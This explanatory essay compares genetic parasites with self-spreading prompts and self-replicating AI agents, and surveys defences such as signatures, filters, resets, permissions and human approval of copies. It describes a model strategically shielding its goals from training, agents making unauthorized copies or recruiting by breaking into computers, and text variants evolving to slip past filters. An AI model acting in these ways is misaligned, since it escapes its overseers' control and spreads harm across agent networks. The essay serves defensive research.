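Another comparison is between selfish genetic elements and groups of weights within a single model. Developers usually train models by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the model's errors. One openly speculative suggestion is that a circuit, a group of weights that together perform some function, could resist these adjustments and persist while making the whole model worse, somewhat like a meiotic driver.

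A circuit might resist change without understanding anything about training, either because the updates don't reach it or because disturbing it would make the model worse at its task. A model that understood its training could instead behave strategically to protect its goals from being changed. The same proposal compares this second case to cancer, in which a line of cells evades the body's controls.

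A harmful circuit could plausibly last. Gradient descent takes small steps, so it can get stuck where every small change increases the errors, even if removing the whole circuit would reduce them. But a circuit that lasts doesn't necessarily spread. A meiotic driver replaces its rival in some of the offspring, whereas nothing copies such a circuit to other parts of the model, so the circuit fails the first of the four tests.

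A circuit that has no effect may not last. Many training methods include weight decay, which makes every weight slightly smaller at each step unless the updates counteract it. If each step removes one part in 100,000, an unused weight shrinks to about 5% of its original size after 300,000 steps. Unused parts of Spiegelman's RNA and Hintze's programs similarly disappeared, though for a different reason.

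The proposal also notes that gradient descent has no equivalent of recombination. In genomes, recombination breaks up the gene combinations that many drivers need, so models might seem less protected without it.

Gradient descent may have less need for recombination than natural selection does. Natural selection acts on whole organisms, so recombination is important for separating a useful allele from a harmful one nearby. Gradient descent instead calculates a separate adjustment for each weight. Copying a complete model also resembles cloning, which gives a selfish element no advantage over other genes.

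When developers merge two models, a circuit from one may enter a line of models that lacked it, much as sex brings a transposon into a new family line. A circuit that survived merging unusually often could then spread without being useful. Researchers could test for this by repeatedly merging models that have a known circuit with models that lack it and measuring how often the circuit survives. There is no clear example yet of a circuit that has spread this way by accident.

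### Variation by design

Mutations arise whether or not they are useful, but people and AI systems can make changes that they expect to work. A press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research about the paper by Müller and colleagues says that evolvable AI could inherit acquired traits and improve by design. An article on Stuff describes how a language model might work out what it needs to replicate and then find the necessary code.

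Design matters most when a useful change has several parts. If each of two mutations occurs in one copy in a million, both occur together in one copy in a trillion. Evolution can acquire them one at a time if the first is useful or harmless, but a programmer can write both parts at once. A replicator with a designer could therefore overcome obstacles that would stop a transposon for a very long time.

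Design also makes biology a less reliable guide. Boudry and Friederich argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct more of it, whether those agents are human developers or AI systems that redesign themselves. Knowing the designer's goals may be more useful for predicting what a designed replicator will do next than knowing which of its past versions spread best.

### Exact copies and loose paraphrases

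Boudry and Friederich cite an estimate that organisms such as animals and plants make at most about one mutation for every ten billion DNA letters they copy. At that rate, copying a human genome, which has roughly three billion letters, would produce a mutation less than a third of the time. Computers normally copy files without any errors.

Exact copying stops evolution unless something else introduces variation. Boudry and Friederich say that most computer viruses have no other source of variation, which makes them a marginal case of natural selection. But exact copying also prevents decay. A silenced transposon eventually decays, while a text in an online archive stays the same for as long as the archive lasts and could start spreading again if an agent reads it years later.

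When language models put a text in their own words, the copying is far less accurate than DNA replication. Suppose that a text needs *L* separate details in order to spread, and that each has a probability *q* of surviving a paraphrase. The chance that all of them survive is *q*ᴸ. If each working text leads to an average of *b* paraphrases, then

R = *bq*ᴸ

If a text depends on 20 details and each has a 95% chance of surviving a paraphrase, only 36% of paraphrases still work, so each copy must be paraphrased about 2.8 times on average for the text to spread. If the text depends on only five details, 77% still work and an average of 1.3 paraphrases is enough. Paraphrasing should therefore favor texts that need few details, or texts whose missing details the next model is likely to restore by itself.

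### Defenders who can plan

Natural selection can't prepare a genome for a particular transposon before it arrives. A suppressor has to arise by mutation and then takes many generations to spread. Developers, by contrast, can study a threat in advance, design a response and install it on every copy of a model they control. A software update can reach most users within days.

Developers can also keep an unused defense if they expect the threat to return, whereas Koonin and colleagues expect evolving hosts to lose defenses they no longer use. Competition could still push companies to remove costly protections, but Boudry and Friederich note that aviation became safer in a competitive market, helped by regulation and by customers who cared about safety.

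Boudry expects a contest between harmful AI and its defenders to resemble the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has continued for decades without a worldwide catastrophe. He also points out that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. The second argument is weaker because we mostly see the hosts that survived.

Planning also works only if someone notices the problem, and nobody noticed *Spoink* while it was spreading through the world's fruit flies. Developers may find problems easier to notice because computers can log every message, but they would still have to know which repeated texts matter.

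### Hosts without a history of resistance

Living things descend from ancestors that survived many earlier parasites. When the P element reached *D. melanogaster*, the flies had no piRNAs against it, but they already had the machinery to make them.

Organisms have faced genetic parasites for millions of years, and AI systems have no comparable history. Agents that exchange messages and save them in memory files are only a few years old, and developers have mostly selected them for usefulness. An agent that follows instructions well may also follow harmful ones that arrive in a message. So we can't assume that an agent resists harmful instructions just because it is widely used, as we might assume that a widespread organism resists parasites.

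Many agents also run on the same few models. A text that affects one agent may therefore affect many others, whereas a genetically varied population is more likely to include some resistant individuals. The agents' instructions and tools differ, and Papadopoulos and colleagues found that even a short warning in the system prompt can make agents resistant. But if developers replace a resistant model with a more susceptible one, a large part of the host population can lose its resistance at once.

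## Which of the genome's defenses could be used in AI systems, and at what cost?

A defense against a replicator only has to keep the reproduction number R below 1, so that each copy leaves fewer than one new copy on average. It can do this without destroying every copy. A made-up example shows what this could require for a text that spreads between agents.

Suppose that an agent with a copied instruction in its notes repeats it to four other agents a day, that 10% of them adopt it, and that it stays in the notes for five days. Then

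R = 4 × 0.1 × 5 = 2

and the number of new carriers doubles with each round of copying. If the operator clears the notes every day, the instruction lasts one day instead of five, and R falls to 0.4.

The operator could also reduce the number of contacts or the share of agents that adopt the instruction. R is the product of all three numbers, so several weak measures can replace one strong one. Lowering each number by a quarter reduces R from 2 to about 0.84.

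Even when R is below 1, each case that enters from outside the network leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) cases, including itself. That is about 1.7 cases when R is 0.4 and five when R is 0.8. If ten agents a day pick up such an instruction this way and R is 0.8, the network will average about 50 cases a day.

Agents that copy themselves raise the same problem. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) describes unauthorized copies that each leave fewer than one successor on average. The expected number of unauthorized copies can still grow without limit if a growing population of authorized agents keeps producing them.

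Occasional cleaning does little against a text that spreads quickly. *AgentWorm* (2026) projects how an attack would spread if each carrier met five other agents per cycle. With the most security-conscious model, the attack succeeded in 40% of contacts, so each carrier could convert two others per cycle. If operators cleaned 5% of carriers per cycle, about 95% of agents would still end up carrying the attack. By the same formula, cleaning half of the carriers per cycle would leave about 37% of agents carrying it, and operators would have to clean more than two thirds per cycle to stop the spread.

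### Counterparts of the biological defenses

| Defense in living things | Possible measure in AI systems | Status | Origin of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| piRNAs that record past invaders | Signatures of known self-spreading texts | Long used against computer viruses; tested in agents against other attacks | Inference for piRNAs; researchers have used antibodies as a model |
| Detection of traces left by copying | Flagging text that asks readers to pass it on | No known test of a filter | Inference |
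| Control over which cells reproduce | Permissions, records of origin, human approval of new copies | Permissions in use; approval of reproduction proposed | Published |
| A separate germline | Keeping agents' output out of training data | Proposed | Inference |
| A single-cell stage and compartments | Clearing notes and separating groups of agents | In use for other reasons; effect on spread mostly modeled | Inference |

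Where the table gives "inference", the comparison follows from the biology and doesn't come from a published proposal.

### Memory of past attacks

A signature is a short description of a known threat, which software compares with incoming files or messages. Antivirus programs have relied on signatures for decades. Like piRNAs, signatures detect an invader because the host, or another host, has been exposed to it before.

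In the 1990s, two groups of computer scientists modeled virus defenses on the immune system. Stephanie Forrest and her colleagues generated random patterns, discarded those that matched a computer's normal data, and kept the rest as detectors. A later match meant that something had changed, so the method could in principle catch an unfamiliar virus. Jeffrey Kephart's group at IBM automated how signatures were produced. Customers' computers sent suspicious programs to a central laboratory, which let the programs infect decoys, extracted a signature and distributed it.

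Kephart's approach had more commercial success. IBM partnered with the antivirus company Symantec in the late 1990s, and Symantec built the system into its products. Automatic analysis and rapid distribution of signatures later became standard in the industry. Forrest's approach mainly influenced intrusion detection research. It could require a very large number of detectors, and it raised false alarms when a computer's normal behavior changed.

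Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a similar memory for agents, described in *AgentAntibody*. It defends against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. When a user reports a successful attack, the system stores a general description of how it worked, without names or addresses, so it can recognize similar attacks.

The system started with no descriptions. After five attacks, 35.0% had succeeded. After 80, the overall rate was down to 6.1%, so only about 4% of the last 75 succeeded. The system had stored an average of 2.44 descriptions by then, so it wasn't memorizing every attack.

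A system like this can usually learn from an attack only after suffering it, much as flies make piRNAs against a P element only after it has multiplied. Weng and colleagues also tried a "vaccine" of descriptions that volunteers had written without seeing the attacks. Operators could also share descriptions between agents, so that an attack on one helped protect many others. But the attacks in these tests were designed to cause harmful actions, not to spread, so the results don't show how much such a memory would lower R.

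### Recognizing a request to be copied

Some genomes detect transposons they have not encountered before by their missing introns or duplicated DNA. The closest equivalent for text may be a filter that flags any message containing a request to save it and pass it on.

The best evidence that this could work comes from Papadopoulos and colleagues, who found that a short warning in the system prompt almost completely stopped texts from spreading. The agents recognized the texts themselves, without a separate filter. Neither a warning nor a filter would necessarily stop a false claim that agents repeat because they believe it. Such a claim contains no request that an agent or filter could detect, just as cut-and-paste transposons don't show the lack of introns that HUSH responds to.

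A filter would also catch useful messages, such as an agent's request that others pass on a warning about a broken server. Even a low rate of false alarms matters when harmful texts are rare. Suppose agents exchange a million messages a day, of which 100 contain a self-spreading text. A filter that catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest raises about 1,100 alarms, and about 1,000 of them are false.

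If the filter deletes everything it flags, the agents lose those 1,000 messages. Weng and colleagues reduce this kind of loss by choosing a narrower response where possible, such as removing one passage or asking the user to confirm one action. When users report a false alarm, the system also narrows the description that caused it.

### Control over copying

Multicellular organisms control which cells reproduce, and cancer develops when this control fails. Cadotte uses this comparison with AI agents to argue that developers should specify in advance who may copy an agent, what its successors inherit and which resources they can obtain.

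Müller and colleagues propose controls on replication. According to the press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want AI reproduction to remain under centralized human control that is "absolute and complete". Rana and Singh translate this into more specific rules:

- Developers keep records of descent for prompts, memories, tools and merged models.
- Each variant of an agent carries a digital signature, and its developer can revoke it.
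- Agents can't obtain cloud computers on their own or start new instances without supervision.
- Agents run in isolated environments, and a separate system records their riskiest actions.

Nobody seems to have tested these rules together against a replicator, though some of the parts exist. Weng and colleagues describe several defenses against prompt injection that track where text came from or restrict what an agent can do with it. Records of descent could be especially useful after an outbreak, because an operator could use them to find and withdraw every copy of a text. Genomes have no equivalent, since a fly can't withdraw a transposon it has passed to its offspring.

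Human approval can also determine whether copying sustains itself. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) treats the rate at which the software around an agent approves its requests as the average number of offspring in a branching process, a standard model of family lines. If each copy of an agent makes 20 requests to copy itself, the population grows on average whenever reviewers approve more than 5% of them.

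Reviewing every action would take too much time. Crawley and Tanaka report that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem. If each agent asked for approval five times a day and each decision took 30 seconds, reviewers would need more than 400 hours a day. Requiring approval only for creating agents or changing their standing instructions would take far less time, but would leave ordinary messages unchecked.

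Operators might not have to screen all agents equally. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured how an attack spread among agents that read material shared by others. Of the infected agents that had time to spread it, 43% infected nobody, while the most infectious 20% caused 62% of new infections. If screening could stop all spread from that 20%, an R of 2 would fall to 0.76, compared with 1.6 if the same share of agents were screened at random. Operators can't know in advance which agents will infect the most others, but *Share-Borne AI Virus* suggests starting with the most widely read ones.

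### Protecting what later models inherit

A separate germline keeps most changes in the body from reaching the next generation. Similarly, an agent's post can influence later models only if developers train on it. People who study spiral personas have proposed removing texts about them from training data. Developers already filter training data for other purposes, but no published test seems to have measured whether filtering keeps a self-spreading text from returning in later models.

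Filtering by topic would miss some traits, because models can pass them on through text that never mentions them, as they did with a preference for particular animals. Developers could instead exclude all output from agents, but this would require reliable records of where each text came from. It would also remove a lot of useful material, since developers often train models on AI output deliberately.

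Operators could also stop agents from editing the file that becomes part of their system prompt. In the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, agents that saved a text in this file passed it on about three times as often as agents that saved it elsewhere. If the restriction made all agents behave like those that saved the text elsewhere, the average rate of spread would fall by about two thirds. The real effect could be smaller, because the agents that chose the system prompt file may have been more likely to spread the text anyway. Agents would also lose a good place to store lessons that they need in every session.

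### Resets and separate groups

An animal that grows from a single cell leaves behind whatever accumulated in the rest of its parents' bodies. Clearing an agent's notes can have a similar effect, but only if it removes every copy. In the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, clearing the conversation didn't stop the texts, because copies survived in files.

Resets also provide no lasting protection. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which models the spread of unsafe behavior as an epidemic, points out that an agent can become susceptible again after a reset. A fly that silences a transposon, by contrast, usually passes the defense to its offspring.

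The timing of resets can also matter. Cadotte gives an example in which either of two sets of rules would eliminate a population if used alone, but alternating them doubles it every generation. Something similar could happen with a text that moves between shared documents and agents' notes. Suppose that each copy lasts a day and produces two copies in the other place. Clearing only the documents every morning, or only the notes, stops the spread within two days. But if the operator alternates between the two, the text can always be in the place that isn't being cleared, and the number of copies doubles daily.

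The main drawback of a reset is lost memory. An agent that works on a project for weeks needs to know what it has already tried. In the example at the start of this discussion, clearing the notes every two days would limit R to 0.8. The agents would lose less of their work than with daily resets, but each arrival would lead to five cases instead of 1.7. Operators could also restore notes from an earlier version they had checked, though checking takes time.

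Separating groups of agents limits the damage a single harmful text can do, much as droplets protected RNA from parasites. If 1,000 agents work in isolated groups of ten, a text that enters one group can reach at most ten agents. But a useful discovery can't leave the group either. Bacteria face the same trade-off when they shut out foreign DNA.

### Partial control selects for evasion

Antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. Müller and colleagues argue that imperfect control of evolving AI would have the same effect, because the variants best able to escape it would leave the most copies. Boudry, who thinks current AI is still under human control, agrees that such selection would make self-replicating AI very hard to eliminate if it ever escaped.

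Suppose a text has an R of 2, and a filter blocks 80% of its new copies, reducing R to 0.4. About one copy in 1,000 is a variant that the filter misses. The variant has an R of only 1.5, so without the filter it would become rarer relative to the original.

| Round of copying | Copies of the original | Copies of the variant | Variant's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 160 | 2 | 1% |
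| 4 | 26 | 5 | 17% |
| 6 | 4 | 11 | 74% |
| 10 | 0 | 58 | Nearly 100% |
| 17 | 0 | 985 | 100% |

After six rounds, the total has fallen by more than 98%, and the filter seems to have worked. By round 17, there are almost as many copies as at the start, and the filter detects none of them. These figures are averages, and a single copy of the variant could easily disappear by chance before spreading.

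Texts can evolve to evade a signature only if a variant that the signature misses can arise and its copies keep the change. Similarly, resistance spread in mosquitoes with the engineered gene drives only when a mutation could restore the target gene's function. A good signature should therefore match something a text needs in order to spread. A request to be passed on may be a better target than a particular phrase, but the signature would still miss a text that spreads without one.

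A control that affects all variants equally gives none of them an advantage. Daily resets, for example, shorten the lifetime of every text in an agent's notes regardless of content, but they can still favor a text that ends up somewhere the reset doesn't reach. Several different controls are harder to evade, because a variant that escapes one may not escape the others. This protection is weaker against a person or AI system that deliberately designs a text to escape them all.

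Acting early also leaves fewer chances for a copy to evade the filter. Suppose that one copy in 100,000 escapes it. If the operator turns on the filter when there are 1,000 copies, and it reduces R to 0.4, there will be about 1,700 copies in total before the text disappears, and the chance that at least one escapes is under 2%. If the operator waits until there are a million copies, at least one will almost certainly escape.

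Selection can undermine a safety test even if nothing evades detection. Cadotte shows that a population can come to exceed a certified limit even if no agent changes its behavior. For example, suppose 90% of agents have a 1% chance of making an unauthorized copy and the other 10% have a 5% chance. The average is 1.4%, which is below a limit of 2%. If the riskier agents multiply 10% faster per generation, the average passes 2% after 12 generations.

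### Acting before a population is large

In Crawley and Tanaka's population model, agents recruit others by breaking into computers, and only groups above a critical size grow, which ecologists call a strong Allee effect. This gives another reason to act early, while a group is still below that size.

Suppose that a test group of *N*₀ agents succeeds with probability *p*₀, and that growth requires a success probability above *p*\*. If *β* measures how much a larger group improves the chance of success, the critical size is

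*N*₀[(1 − *p*₀)/(1 − *p*\*)]^(1/*β*)

In one example, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time but needs a 20% success rate to grow. With *β* at 0.035, each doubling of the group prevents only about 2.4% of the remaining failures. Even so, the critical size is only about 463 agents, so a laboratory that tested 16 would see them decline and could wrongly conclude that any number was safe.

In this model, removing half of the agents could end an outbreak or delay it, depending on how many there are. If there are 900, the remaining 450 are below the threshold and should decline, but if there are 1,000, the remaining 500 should grow back. A text with an R of 2 has no threshold, because a single copy can start an outbreak. Early action against it mainly prevents harm and reduces the chance that an evasive variant arises.

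Stronger defenses can raise the threshold. If defenders removed agents a quarter faster, the required success probability would rise from 20% to 25%, and the critical size would rise from 463 to about 2,900. Better models would lower the threshold. If 16 agents succeeded 15% of the time instead of 10%, about 90 agents would be enough for growth.

The formula's sensitivity also makes its predictions unreliable. Crawley and Tanaka estimated *β* from OpenAI's published results for one, four and 16 agents on a cybersecurity test. Their estimates ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, this range gives a critical size between about 90 and 1,800. The test didn't measure whether agents could recruit others, and a curve fitted to three group sizes is weak evidence about much larger groups.

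The threshold can also change or disappear if large groups coordinate poorly. In one version of the model, only groups of between about 760 and 2,600 agents grow, because agents in larger groups interfere with each other. In another, each added agent eventually helps so little that no group can grow if *β* is below about 0.026.

Crawley and Tanaka therefore recommend "population pacing", in which developers gradually increase the number of agents in a controlled environment, measure how their abilities change, and re-estimate the threshold for each new model. This is expensive, but the published tests used only 16 agents, far fewer than the 10,000 in actual use. Tests should also include different kinds of agents together, since Cadotte shows that two lineages can each decline alone but grow when they interact.

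### Paying for a defense in advance

A warning in the system prompt has very little downside, while resets, isolation and human approval can interfere with useful work every day. Companies may be reluctant to adopt these stronger defenses before an outbreak, because a company without them could get more work from its agents as long as nothing went wrong. Similarly, bacteria can grow faster after losing a defense they don't currently need.

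Müller and colleagues, replying to Boudry, argue for acting before the danger is obvious. They want regulators to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, and they cite the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. Under that principle, a lack of full scientific certainty shouldn't delay "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. The principle supports early action but doesn't specify which measures are cost-effective.

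Rana and Singh would reserve the strictest controls for systems that can evolve. A chatbot that can't start new instances or pass on its memory wouldn't need the same restrictions as a large group of agents that can do both. This would avoid much of the burden of the controls, as long as regulators could tell when a system had gained those abilities.
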